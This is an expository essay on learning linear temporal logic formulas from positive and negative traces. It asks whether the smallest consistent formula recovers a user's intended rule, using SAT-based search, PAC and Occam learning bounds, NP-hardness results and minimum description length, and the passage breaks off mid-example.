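# Whether the Smallest Consistent Temporal Formula Recovers the Intended Task

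## What it means to learn the smallest formula that fits a set of traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about how a system behaves over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and people now also use it to monitor running systems, plan robot movements and set goals for learning agents. An LTL formula expresses a rule such as "every pickup leads to a delivery", and a computer can check whether a recorded run of the system obeys it.

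Neider and Roy (2025), in their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe writing such formulas by hand as tedious and error-prone, and they call the shortage of formal specifications a major bottleneck for verification. Instead, a person can supply examples of good and bad behaviour, and a program can find a formula that fits them. Usually many formulas fit, and the common convention is to return the shortest. This raises the question of when the shortest formula is the rule the person had in mind.

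### Traces and temporal operators

An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact about one moment, such as "the robot is at the goal". A trace is a sequence that records which atomic propositions are true at each moment. Pnueli's logic is defined over infinite traces. Its variant for finite traces, LTLf, suits robot runs and program logs because they end. The traces below are finite and have at least one moment.

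*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses the example of a service robot with two atomic propositions, pickup and deliver. One possible run is {pickup}; {}; {deliver}, in which the robot picks something up, does neither action at the next step, and then delivers.

Formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators. Every formula is true or false at each moment of a trace:

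- F φ ("eventually") is true at a moment if φ is true then or at some later moment.
- G φ ("always") is true at a moment if φ is true then and at every later moment.
- X φ ("next") is true at a moment if there is a next moment and φ is true at it.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at a moment if ψ is true then or later, and φ is true at every moment before that point, starting from now.

A formula accepts a trace if it is true at the trace's first moment, and rejects the trace otherwise.

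The X defined here is the strong "next". At the last moment of a trace, X φ is false for every φ, because no next moment exists. Therefore ¬X true holds only at the last moment, and formulas can use it to mark the end of a trace.

Roy and Huang's user wants every pickup to lead to a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. As a formula, this is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). To evaluate it on the run above, start with the innermost parts and work outwards:

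| Formula | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickup | true | false | false |
| deliver | false | false | true |
| ¬pickup | false | true | true |
| ¬pickup U deliver | false | true | true |
| X(¬pickup U deliver) | true | true | false |
| pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver) | true | true | true |
| G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) | true | true | true |

In the U row, the "until" formula is true at moment 2, because a delivery comes at moment 3 and the robot picks nothing up while it waits. It is false at moment 1, because pickup is true and no delivery has happened yet. The X row is the U row shifted one moment earlier, with "false" at the end. The implication then holds at every moment (at moments 2 and 3 because no pickup happens), so the whole formula is true at moment 1 and accepts the trace.

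Suppose the robot picks up a second object before delivering, giving the trace {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver}. The "until" formula is false at moment 2, so the X formula is false at moment 1. The implication therefore fails at moment 1, and the whole formula rejects the trace. A looser rule, G(pickup → F deliver), accepts it because a delivery eventually comes. The two rules agree on the first run, so a learner needs a trace like this one, where they disagree, to determine which rule the user wants.

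### Samples, consistency and size

A sample consists of two finite sets of traces with no trace in common. The positive traces are examples of acceptable behaviour, and the negative traces are examples of unacceptable behaviour. A formula is consistent with the sample if it accepts every positive trace and rejects every negative one. Negative traces are needed because, as Neider and Roy point out, the smallest formula consistent with positive traces alone is "true", which accepts everything.

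The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, where each occurrence of a proposition or operator is one node. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) gives the example F(a ∧ F b), which has size 5. The robot rule has size 8. Other authors count differently (Roy and Huang treat ¬pickup as one node), and the choice can change which formula is smallest.

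A consistent formula is smallest if no smaller formula is consistent. Roy and Huang start their robot example with two labelled traces, few enough to search for a smallest consistent formula by hand. The positive trace is {pickup}; {deliver}. The negative trace is the single moment {pickup, deliver}, in which the robot does both at once.

At size 1, the only candidates are the two propositions, apart from the constants true and false, which cannot separate any traces. The formula pickup accepts both traces, and deliver misclassifies both. At size 2, there are eight candidates, formed by putting ¬, F, G or X in front of either proposition. The only two that work are ¬deliver, which requires no delivery at the first moment, and X deliver, which requires a delivery at the second.

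Neither is what the user wants. The intended rule also fits the sample, but it has size 8, so the search finds smaller formulas first. Two traces are very little evidence. Roy and Huang's learner then has the user label more traces, and it needed 20 labels in total to reach the intended rule, or 16 when the user also gave a hint in plain language.

### The size-by-size search

Searching by hand soon becomes impractical, because the number of formulas grows by a factor approaching seven with each added node, according to a count cited in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021). Much later work builds on the method in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018), which uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver for the search. A SAT solver takes a list of constraints on true-or-false variables and either finds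 values that meet all of them or proves that none exist.

The learner starts with size n = 1. It gives the solver constraints that can be satisfied exactly when some formula of size n is consistent with the sample. If the solver finds no solution, the learner raises n by one and tries again. When the solver finds a solution, the learner builds the formula from the solver's values and returns it. Every smaller size has already failed, so no smaller formula is consistent with the sample.

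The solver's variables describe an unknown formula. Some record each node's label, for example "node 3 is U" or "node 1 is pickup". Others record each node's left and right children. The rest hold the truth value of each node's subformula at each moment of each trace, forming one copy of the table above per trace. The constraints require each node's row in these tables to follow from its children's rows. They also require the top node to be true at the first moment of every positive trace and false at the first moment of every negative one.

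Neider and Gavran set this up for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, and they measure a formula's size by its number of distinct subformulas, so a repeated part counts only once. In *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, Camacho and McIlraith (2019) used the same outer loop to learn from finite traces. They derive their constraints through a type of automaton, but Neider and Roy judge the resulting encoding almost identical to the earlier one.

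A learner can also find the smallest formula by enumeration, without a solver. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that builds all formulas of size 1, then all of size 2 and so on, and stores each formula's truth values at every moment of every trace. If two formulas have the same truth values throughout, the search keeps only one, because swapping one for the other inside a larger formula would not change the results on the sample. In Roy and Huang's learner, enumeration took 8.8 seconds on average for targets of size 7 (by their count), and the SAT version took 22.4 seconds.

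Both engines slow down badly as formulas grow, and a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Mascle and colleagues proved that finding a smallest formula is NP-complete for most combinations of operators they studied, even with an alphabet of two or three letters. Bathie and colleagues enumerate fully only up to about size 8 and then join those formulas with "and" and "or", which gives up the guarantee of a smallest result. Only half of the twelve lines of work in Neider and Roy's table come with that guarantee.

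### Why size needs a limit at all

Without a limit on size the problem is trivial. For the two-trace robot sample, one can describe the positive trace completely:

pickup ∧ ¬deliver ∧ X(¬pickup ∧ deliver ∧ ¬X true)

This formula has 14 nodes and accepts only the positive trace. If a sample has more positive traces, we can write a formula like this for each and join them with "or". The combined formula accepts those traces and no others, so it is consistent with the sample whenever no trace is both positive and negative.

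The part of the formula that marks the end of the trace is easy to forget. Camacho and McIlraith give a formula of this type without it, which fails when a negative trace is a prefix of a positive one. Adding ¬X true fixes this.

Neider and Gavran's construction gives a slightly smaller formula. For each pair of a positive and a negative trace, it finds the first moment at which the two differ and describes that difference with a chain of X operators. For n positive and n negative traces, all of length ℓ, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, bound the size of a separating formula by O(n·ℓ²). Because such a formula exists, the size-by-size search is also guaranteed to stop.

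The long formula is a poor answer. It rejects {pickup}; {}; {deliver}, a good run, only because the robot took a moment longer. The formula overfits the sample and is useless beyond it. Neider and Gavran limit size both to avoid overfitting and because they believe people understand small formulas more easily than large ones.

Neither overfitting nor readability shows that the smallest formula is the intended one. Overfitting is a reason to reject the 14-node description, but the user's rule is also among the consistent formulas between 2 and 14 nodes. The formula ¬deliver is about as readable as a formula can be, but it isn't the user's rule.

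Readability matters a lot when the aim is to explain a difference. Neider and Gavran ran their learner on a leader election protocol for a group of computers, using 20 traces in which the computers committed to different leaders and 20 in which they all agreed. The learner returned ¬recv(2,1) U comm(1), which means that computer 1 committed to a leader before it received a message from computer 2. This distinguished the two groups and points to a likely cause of the disagreement. The researchers had no hidden rule for the learner to find. They wanted to know what separated the groups, and a short consistent formula shows that directly. A user who has a rule in mind also needs the formula to match that rule.

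Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, describe how the smallest formula that fits the traces can miss the intended rule. A developer hopes to find a rule of the form G(a → F b), where every a leads to a later b. The learner instead returns a ∨ ¬b, because that is the smallest formula that separates the traces. This formula has no temporal operator, so it concerns only the first moment of a trace.

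Camacho and McIlraith give a different reason for minimality, which is that simpler models tend to generalise better. If true, this would be much more relevant than readability to whether the smallest formula recovers the intended task. They present it as a common principle without arguing for it, so it needs support from elsewhere.

### Ties

The smallest consistent formula is not always unique. The robot sample has two, ¬deliver and X deliver. They are not equivalent, because on the trace {deliver}; {deliver} the first is false and the second is true.

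Neider and Gavran acknowledge that several inequivalent smallest formulas can exist. Their method returns whichever one the solver finds, so the formula a user sees depends on the solver's inner workings. They leave preferences among these formulas to future work. The user can ask for another formula, and Camacho and McIlraith note that a solver that lists all solutions would produce every consistent formula up to a given size. Roy and Huang's enumeration breaks ties by a fixed textual order, which makes the result repeatable but is unrelated to what the user wants.

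More labels can settle a tie, sometimes by ruling out both formulas. The user's rule accepts the trace {deliver}; {deliver} because it contains no pickup, and that label eliminates ¬deliver. The rule also accepts a single moment in which nothing happens, which eliminates X deliver. Both formulas were wrong, but even if one had been right, the method would have had no reason to choose it over the other while they were tied.

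### Three meanings of success

The target formula is the one that expresses the intended task. In an experiment, the researchers know it and can compare it with the formula the learner returns. Papers make this comparison in different ways, so the same result can count as a success in one and a failure in another.

The strictest test is whether the learner returns the same text as the target, but this test rejects many correct formulas. When Roy and Huang let their learner compare its current formula with every other remaining candidate, all 100 runs on unrestricted traces ended with a formula equivalent to the target, but only 85 ended with the target itself. Exact matches were rare in *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), where neural networks predict formulas from traces. Two formulas can look quite different and mean the same thing. For example,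 GF a and FG a are both true on non-empty finite traces exactly when a is true at the last moment, although they are not equivalent on infinite traces.

A more sensible test is whether the two formulas accept the same traces. A computer can check this by searching for a trace on which they disagree. For a U b and F b, the shortest such trace has two moments, with neither a nor b true in the first and only b true in the second. F b accepts this trace, but a U b rejects it because a is not true before b. If a complete search finds no such trace, the formulas are equivalent.

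Whether two formulas express the same task can depend on which traces are possible. In Roy and Huang's simulated taxi, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "a pickup happens and then the passenger is delivered" are equivalent, because the simulation allows no delivery without a pickup. They are not equivalent over all traces, and the difference would matter if someone used the rule in another simulation that allowed delivery without a pickup.

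The most lenient test measures how often the learned formula misclassifies new traces. A formula can do well on this test and still miss most of the task. In *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021), a solver-based learner returned the one-node formula b, which classified 91% of the traces correctly despite missing much of the target.

A learned formula can score perfectly on test plans without describing the intended task. Camacho and McIlraith generated plans for four behaviours, each of which ships a set of orders in its own fixed sequence, and trained their learner to distinguish one behaviour from the rest. Most of the learned formulas had size 3. One of them, which requires that order 5 stay unshipped until a certain number of stacks is available, scored perfectly on the test plans. It describes a condition that happens to accompany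 the shipping sequence under the constraints of that planning problem, rather than the sequence itself.

Roy and Huang measured how wide this gap can be. A quicker version of their learner compares its formula with only three alternatives before it stops, and in simulated environments it returned 135 formulas that were not equivalent to their targets. Testing each formula on up to 300 random runs exposed only 21 of them. The others disagreed with their targets on at most an estimated 0.2% of runs. That is probably good enough for sorting logs, but it may not be for a safety rule, because the rare run on which the formulas disagree could be the accident the user wanted to rule out.

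An error rate also depends on how often each kind of trace appears, so the same formula can score well in one test and badly in another. Error bounds for short formulas are useful, but they only limit the error rate. From here on, "recovery" means the stronger result of returning a formula that accepts exactly the traces the target formula accepts, even if the two are written differently.

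## What Occam learning guarantees about short formulas

Camacho and McIlraith preferred small formulas because simpler models tend to generalise better. Learning theorists have proved a version of this claim that applies unchanged to temporal formulas, but shortness matters less in the proof than people often assume.

### Probably approximately correct learning

The theorem belongs to a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Suppose some source, such as a robot on its daily runs, produces traces at random. The learner doesn't know the source's probability distribution. It receives m independent traces, each labeled according to the target formula. The error of a formula is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new trace from the same source.

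The user chooses ε, the highest error they will tolerate, and δ, the highest chance they will tolerate of an unlucky sample, such as one in which the robot happens to make the same run every time. With ε = δ = 0.05, the user wants at least a 95% chance of getting a formula that misclassifies at most 5% of new traces. Given enough traces, a PAC learner meets any such standard for every target in a given class and every distribution.

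For a finite set of formulas H, chosen before anyone looks at the traces, there is a simple rule for how many are enough. If

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula in H that is consistent with the sample has error at most ε. Here |H| is the number of formulas in H.

Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, prove this in a few steps:

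1. Call a formula bad if its error is more than ε. A bad formula classifies one random trace correctly with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The traces are independent, so a bad formula classifies all m correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. H contains at most |H| bad formulas. The chance that at least one of them fits the sample is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
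4. Requiring this to be at most δ, and solving for m, gives the rule.

The proof depends only on how many formulas H contains, not on how long they are. The target doesn't have to be in H. If the target has eight nodes and H contains only formulas with at most five, the same guarantee holds for any formula in H that fits all m traces.

### How many traces the bound requires

A language with three atomic propositions, four unary operators (¬, F, G and X) and four binary operators (∧, ∨, → and U) has 3 formulas of size 1. Putting a unary operator in front of each gives 4 × 3 = 12 formulas of size 2. A formula of size 3 is either a unary operator applied to a formula of size 2 (48 cases) or a binary operator joining two propositions (36 cases), which makes 84. The same method gives 624 formulas of size 4 and 5,088 of size 5, so there are 5,811 formulas of size at most 5.

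For ε = δ = 0.05, the rule gives (ln 5,811 + ln 20) / 0.05 = (8.67 + 3.00) / 0.05 ≈ 233.3, so 234 traces are enough.

The number of traces required grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of |H|. Allowing up to eight nodes raises the count to 3,917,427 formulas, about 670 times as many, but the number of traces rises only to 364. Many of these formulas are equivalent, such as a ∧ b and b ∧ a. Counting equivalent formulas once would shrink H, but even halving it would reduce the requirement by only 14 traces.

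With ten traces, solving the rule for ε gives 11.66 / 10 ≈ 1.17, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1. Keeping (1 − ε)^m in the proof instead of rounding it up to e^(−εm) lowers the bound to 0.69, which is still above the 0.5 error rate expected from tossing a coin. The bound is even weaker with two traces, the number the robot example started with.

The bound also can't explain how Roy and Huang's learner reached the robot rule after 20 labels. The bound gives a sample size of 341 random traces for that example's two propositions, the operators above and a limit of eight nodes. But their learner chose which traces the user should label, and a well-chosen trace can rule out far more formulas than a random one.

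The guarantee has to hold for every target and distribution, including very awkward ones, so a small random sample may still produce a good formula. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, notes that such guarantees can be far too pessimistic for real problems.

### What changes when the learner searches by size

The size-by-size search doesn't fix H in advance, because it keeps raising the size limit until a formula fits. When it stops at five nodes, the user can rely on the figure of 234 traces only if they had decided beforehand to go no further than five.

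A small change repairs this. Split the allowed failure probability δ among the sizes, giving size k a share of δ/(k(k + 1)). The shares add up to δ, since 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. Now apply the earlier bound to each size separately. With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent formula of every size k has error at most

(ln N + ln(k(k + 1)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

where N is the number of formulas of size k. With 234 traces and δ = 0.05, the limits are:

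| Size | Number of formulas | Limit on error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 84 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 624 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 5,088 | 6.4% |
| 8 | 3,484,416 | 9.5% |

Not committing to a maximum size raises the limit for size 5 above 5%. Lowering it back to 5% takes 299 traces.

The smallest consistent formula has the lowest error limit in this table, which is the best mathematical argument for returning it. But the limit is only an upper bound, so a formula with a lower limit can have a higher actual error. Suppose a wrong formula of size 2 and the target of size 8 both fit the sample. The wrong formula's limit is 3.1% and the target's is 9.5%, even though the target's actual error is zero.

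The shares can also be chosen differently, because the proof works for any shares fixed in advance that add up to at most δ. A user who expects a rule of about eight nodes could give size 8 a bigger share, much as one would choose a prior probability, and the limit for formulas of that size would then be lower.

### Low error without recovery

The robot's intended rule has eight nodes, while the looser rule G(pickup → F deliver), which allows a second pickup before the delivery, has five. If the two rules disagree on one run in 500, the looser rule has an error of 0.2%, far below the 5% the user was willing to tolerate. It therefore meets the PAC standard even though it is not the rule the user intended.

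A random sample of 234 runs has about a 63% chance, (499/500)^234, of including none on which the rules disagree. In that case both rules fit the sample, and a search for the smallest formula will return one with at most five nodes. The user would need 1,497 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement.

In principle, enough random traces can recover the target. Suppose the target is in H, and every formula in H that isn't equivalent to it disagrees with it on at least one run in 500. If H is the set of two-proposition formulas of up to eight nodes, then by the same proof, 8,518 runs give at least a 95% chance that every consistent formula in H is equivalent to the target. The user could then return a long consistent formula as safely as a short one. In practice, the user doesn't know how rare these disagreements are, and some may never occur. For example, Roy and Huang's taxi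 simulation never produces a delivery without a pickup.

The guarantee also assumes that future traces come from the same distribution as the sample. People who pick examples to illustrate a rule aren't sampling at random. If a researcher collects equal numbers of good and bad runs even though bad runs are rare, the error bound applies to that artificial mixture.

Acting on the formula can change the distribution too. If a planner used X deliver, one of the smallest formulas in the robot example, as a goal, the robot might attempt a delivery at its second step whether or not it had picked anything up. Such runs might never have appeared in the sample, so a low error on the original distribution would give little assurance about them. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, in a passage Sterkenburg quotes, makes the general objection that people use beliefs to guide actions, which can alter the distribution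 from which the evidence came.

### Occam algorithms

So far the learner's running time has been unlimited. In *Occam's razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) required learners to finish in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They proved that such a learner needs only a nearly smallest consistent hypothesis, not the smallest.

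Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, restate the 1987 definition. Let ℓ(f) be the length of the target f in some fixed notation. An Occam algorithm has two constants, c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1. Given m examples labelled by f, it must

- return a consistent hypothesis of length at most ℓ(f)^c · m^α, and
- run in time polynomial in the length of the sample.

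A learner that always returns the smallest consistent formula meets the length condition with c = 1 and α = 0. The definition also allows much longer formulas. Their length may grow with the number of examples, but it must grow more slowly than that number because α is less than 1.

This last condition excludes memorisation. Kearns and Vazirani note that a learner can always store the sample in a table and answer "negative" for everything else, with the table growing by a fixed amount per example. The temporal equivalent is the long formula from earlier that describes every positive trace in full. It grows by a similar amount with each new positive trace, so it eventually exceeds any limit of the form m^α. Once m is large enough, a formula within the limit compresses the labels, because it can reproduce all m of them from fewer than m bits.

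Compression leads to low error through the same counting argument. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) bit strings of length up to L, so ln|H| grows roughly in proportion to L. If L grows like m^α with α < 1, εm eventually exceeds it, and the finite-class bound applies. As α approaches 1, the number of examples needed grows without limit.

Suppose the target has five nodes, with the three propositions and eight operators used before. A learner that may return up to ten nodes is choosing among about 340 million formulas, and for ε = δ = 0.05 it needs 453 traces, just under twice the 234 needed with the five-node limit. But if the learner may return up to 5√m nodes, which the definition also permits, the same calculation gives roughly 57,000 traces, so a polynomial bound can still require a lot of labelling.

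Blumer and colleagues left open the converse question of whether every class with an efficient PAC learner also has an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt showed in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (journal version 1992) that this is true of classes closed under exception lists. In such a class, one can efficiently turn any hypothesis and finite list of exceptions into a new hypothesis that differs from the original on exactly those exceptions.

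Formulas over finite traces can be corrected one trace at a time. If τ describes one trace completely, including its end, then φ ∨ τ accepts that trace as well as everything φ accepts, and φ ∧ ¬τ rejects that trace but otherwise agrees with φ. This suggests how to turn a PAC learner into an Occam algorithm. The learner finds a formula that is right on most of the sample, and patches of this kind correct the few remaining mistakes. The result is consistent with the sample, and it is shorter than a full table because it lists only the exceptions.

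In Board and Pitt's construction, the length of the output could depend on δ, which is a technical weakness. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removes that dependence and shows that Board and Pitt's version of PAC learning is equivalent to the more common ones. The converse still shows only that some compressing learner exists for these classes. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis note, it gives no reason to think that compressing learners do better than other PAC learners.

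### Why finding the smallest formula is hard

Blumer and colleagues relaxed the requirement to find the smallest hypothesis because finding it is often NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, so no such method exists unless P = NP. Mascle and colleagues proved the hardness result for temporal formulas discussed earlier, and a small example shows where the difficulty comes from.

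Fijalkow and Lagarde, in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, start from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest groups that together include every item on a list. For example, if the items are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the groups are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the best choice is {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

To turn this into a learning problem, use one proposition a and traces with four moments. In the positive trace, a is always true. Each item gets a negative trace, in which a is false at moment i whenever group i contains the item. One extra negative trace has a false only at moment 4:

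| Trace | Moments at which a is false |
|---|---|
| Positive | none |
| Item 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Item 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Item 4 | 3 |
| Extra | 4 |

Suppose the learner may only use X and ∧. A consistent formula has to require a at certain moments, and requiring a at moment 1 rejects the traces for items 1 and 2, just as choosing the first group covers those items. Because of the extra trace, the formula must reach moment 4, so it needs three X operators. Each additional moment it checks adds two nodes. The smallest formula therefore checks as few moments as possible, so finding it means solving the set cover problem. Here the smallest formula is a ∧ XX(a ∧ Xa), which has eight nodes and checks moments 1, 3 and 4. With hundreds of groups, no known method is both fast and always right.

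If the learner could also use G, the answer would be G a, which has two nodes, and the difficulty would disappear. Hardness for a small set of operators therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to the full logic. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) gives a separate proof for full LTL over infinite traces, using traces that never change, so that temporal operators don't help.

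Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "x₂ is false or x₃ is true". Each variable x gets two propositions, one for "x is true" and one for "x is false". In the negative trace, no proposition is ever true. Each clause becomes a positive trace in which the propositions for its options are always true. Each variable also gets a positive trace in which only its two propositions are true. To distinguish this trace from the negative one, the formula must mention at least one of the two. With m variables, the formula therefore needs at least m propositions and m − 1 binary operators to join them, for a total of 2m − 1 nodes.

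Bordais and colleagues set the size limit at 2m − 1, so the formula can mention only one proposition per variable. Any satisfying set of values gives a consistent formula of this size, formed by joining the chosen propositions with "or". The hard part of the proof is showing that any consistent formula within the limit yields a satisfying set of values, even if it uses other operators. In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024), the same researchers prove that learning is NP-complete for LTL and two related logics when formulas may use any number of binary operators. The results are more varied when the number of binary operators is bounded.

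A learner that only needs a compressed formula can sometimes avoid these difficulties. For formulas built from X and ∧, Fijalkow and Lagarde give a fast greedy method. For each possible last moment, it repeatedly adds the check that rejects the most remaining negative traces. With n negative traces, the resulting formula is at most about log(n) times as large as the smallest one. Since log(n) grows more slowly than any power of n, the greedy formula is short enough for the Occam theorem, although it may not be the smallest. Kearns and Vazirani use the same greedy idea to learn rules made of Boolean conditions joined with "and".

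Settling for a solution close to the smallest doesn't always make the problem easy. Mascle and colleagues cite a much stronger negative result by Pitt and Warmuth for deterministic finite automata, another common way to describe sets of traces. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an automaton whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest.

### Whether the theorem justifies Occam's razor

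Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Kearns and Vazirani present the theorem as a formal justification of it in a restricted setting. Others have disputed this for decades, and the disagreement affects what a user can conclude from a short formula.

The main objection is that the theorem depends only on the number of hypotheses. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, nine years before Blumer and colleagues' paper. If we replace the simple hypotheses with any other set of the same size, the analysis gives the same result. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi, 2010) applies the argument to long computer programs, and it applies equally to temporal formulas. Suppose we pick 5,811 formulas with 40 nodes each before looking at any traces. After 234 random traces, any of these formulas that fits them has the same guarantee as a consistent formula with five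 nodes.

In a 1999 paper that Sterkenburg discusses, Pedro Domingos distinguishes two versions of the razor. The first is that simplicity is desirable in itself, which seems reasonable if a person has to read the formula. The second is that, of two hypotheses that fit the sample equally well, the simpler one is likely to have lower error on new data. Domingos rejects the second. The theorem justifies confidence in a hypothesis that fits the sample and comes from a small set chosen in advance, but it doesn't show how to choose the set. Researchers have also tested the second version experimentally, notably on decision trees.

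Herrmann (2020) extends the objection in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* by proving a very similar theorem for a learner that favours the most complex hypotheses. Herrmann argues that if the original theorem supports Occam's razor, this one supports an "Anti-Occam's Razor".

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the two learners aren't equivalent. There may be no most complex hypotheses to choose from. Any temporal formula, for example, can be made longer by putting ¬¬ in front of it. More importantly, a learner needs some assurance that its set contains the target or something close to it. An Occam algorithm has this assurance because its length limit is always at least the length of the target. The 5,811 long formulas come with no such assurance, and in most cases the user would have no reason to expect any of them to fit.

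I find this reply convincing, but it doesn't justify the razor, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't claim that it does. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to believe simpler hypotheses. They see length as a convenient way to organise a search, since it has a natural starting point and the learner can keep raising the limit until the search includes the target.

Sterkenburg defends a more limited version of the razor, in which simplicity is a property of a class of hypotheses rather than of any single one. The measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of traces that the class can label in every possible way. Labelling 13 traces in every way would take 2^13 = 8,192 different formulas. There are only 5,811 formulas of up to five nodes, so their VC dimension is at most 12. When one of these formulas fits 234 traces, the fit is informative because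 it could easily have failed.

Without a size limit, the class of temporal formulas has infinite VC dimension, because any finite sample without contradictory labels has a formula that fits it. A central theorem states that a class has a PAC guarantee for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The user therefore has a good reason to limit formula size before learning, and a lower limit gives a stronger guarantee. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer a three-node formula to a five-node one when both fit the sample and are within the limit.

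Sterkenburg adds that prior knowledge has to limit the preference for simplicity. A class with only one formula has the lowest possible VC dimension, but it is useless unless that formula is right. Likewise, a five-node limit excludes the robot's eight-node rule, however many traces the user labels. A follow-up preprint, Sterkenburg (2026), extends the argument to learners that accept some errors on the sample to get a simpler hypothesis.

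Sterkenburg's defence neither assumes nor tries to show that the true hypothesis is simple. Kelly wants the razor to help pick out the true theory from its rivals, and a user with a particular rule in mind needs the same help. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible targets, a learner that prefers short hypotheses does no better on unseen cases than random guessing, so mathematics alone can't guarantee that help. The preference can help only if the rules people intend tend to be short in the language the learner uses.

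## Minimum description length and simplicity priors

If mathematics alone can't justify preferring short formulas, the preference has to rest on a guess about which rules people want. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a way to express that guess numerically. It selects the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the bits needed to describe the model itself.

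### Two-part codes

Imagine a sender who has to transmit some data to a receiver. The sender first transmits a formula φ, and then transmits the data in a code that takes advantage of φ. The message has length

L(φ) + L(data given φ)

where L counts bits. A longer formula increases the first term, and it is worth sending only if it shortens the second by more.

The sender needs a code for formulas. The two propositions, p and q, and the eight operators used earlier make ten symbols. A code that treats all symbols alike uses log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for each. If the sender writes every operator before its arguments, the receiver can tell where the formula ends without an end marker. A formula with n nodes therefore takes about 3.32n bits.

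Code lengths correspond to probabilities. The ideal code for an outcome of probability P has log₂(1/P) bits, so a formula with code length L(φ) corresponds to a weight of 2^(−L(φ)). In this code, each extra node divides the weight by ten. The weights of all formulas add up to 1/2, so doubling them gives a prior probability distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a formula after seeing the data is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives the data:

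2^(−L(φ)) × 2^(−L(data given φ)) = 2^(−(L(φ) + L(data given φ)))

The right-hand side is largest when the two-part description is shortest, so the formula with the shortest two-part description has the highest posterior probability under a prior proportional to 2^(−L(φ)).

This prior falls steeply with formula size. It gives a 40% probability that the rule is a single proposition, which would concern only the first moment of a trace. The looser five-node robot rule, which allows a second pickup, has a prior of one in 50,000, and the intended eight-node rule one in 50 million. These figures follow from the choice of ten symbols with equal code length, not from data on what people want from robots, and a different language would give different figures.

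### Labels with and without errors

In a labelled sample, the data to transmit are the labels. The traces take the same number of bits to send whichever formula the sender uses, as long as nobody chose them with the formula in mind, so they don't affect the comparison between formulas.

If the labels contain no errors, a consistent formula determines all of them, so the second term is zero. An inconsistent formula gives the observed labels a probability of zero, which rules it out. Only L(φ) is left to minimise, and every node adds the same amount to it, so the smallest consistent formula has the lowest L(φ). The size-by-size search is thus a special case of MDL, and it returns the most probable formula if the labels are perfect and the steep prior is right.

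Now suppose each label is wrong with probability η. If φ disagrees with k of the m labels, the labels cost

k log₂(1/η) + (m − k) log₂(1/(1 − η))

Each additional disagreement adds log₂((1 − η)/η) bits. For η = 0.05 this is 4.25 bits, which is more than one node adds but less than two nodes add. A learner using this score will add one node to fix one label, but it won't add two nodes.

Labelling errors make the robot's intended rule harder to recover. The rule has three more nodes than the looser one, so it takes 9.97 more bits to encode. With perfect labels, a single trace on which the two rules disagree eliminates the looser rule. A 5% error rate raises this to three traces, and a 20% error rate to five. If the rules disagree on one trace in 500, it takes 1,500 random traces on average to see three disagreements. Until then, the learner treats the second pickup as a labelling mistake.

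### Positive traces alone

When a person only demonstrates the task and provides no negative traces, the smallest consistent formula is "true", or something equally weak if the language has no constants. A two-part code can do better, but only with an assumption about how the demonstrations are generated.

The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator picks each trace uniformly at random from those the formula accepts. If the formula accepts N traces, encoding each demonstration takes log₂ N bits. A permissive formula takes few bits to write down, but each demonstration then takes more bits to encode.

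Take traces with four moments. Each moment has four possible combinations of p and q, so there are 4⁴ = 256 traces. The formula p accepts the 128 traces that start with p true, which makes 7 bits per demonstration. G p requires p at all four moments and leaves q free, so it accepts 16 traces, or 4 bits per demonstration. Suppose the learner sees m demonstrations and all of them satisfy G p:

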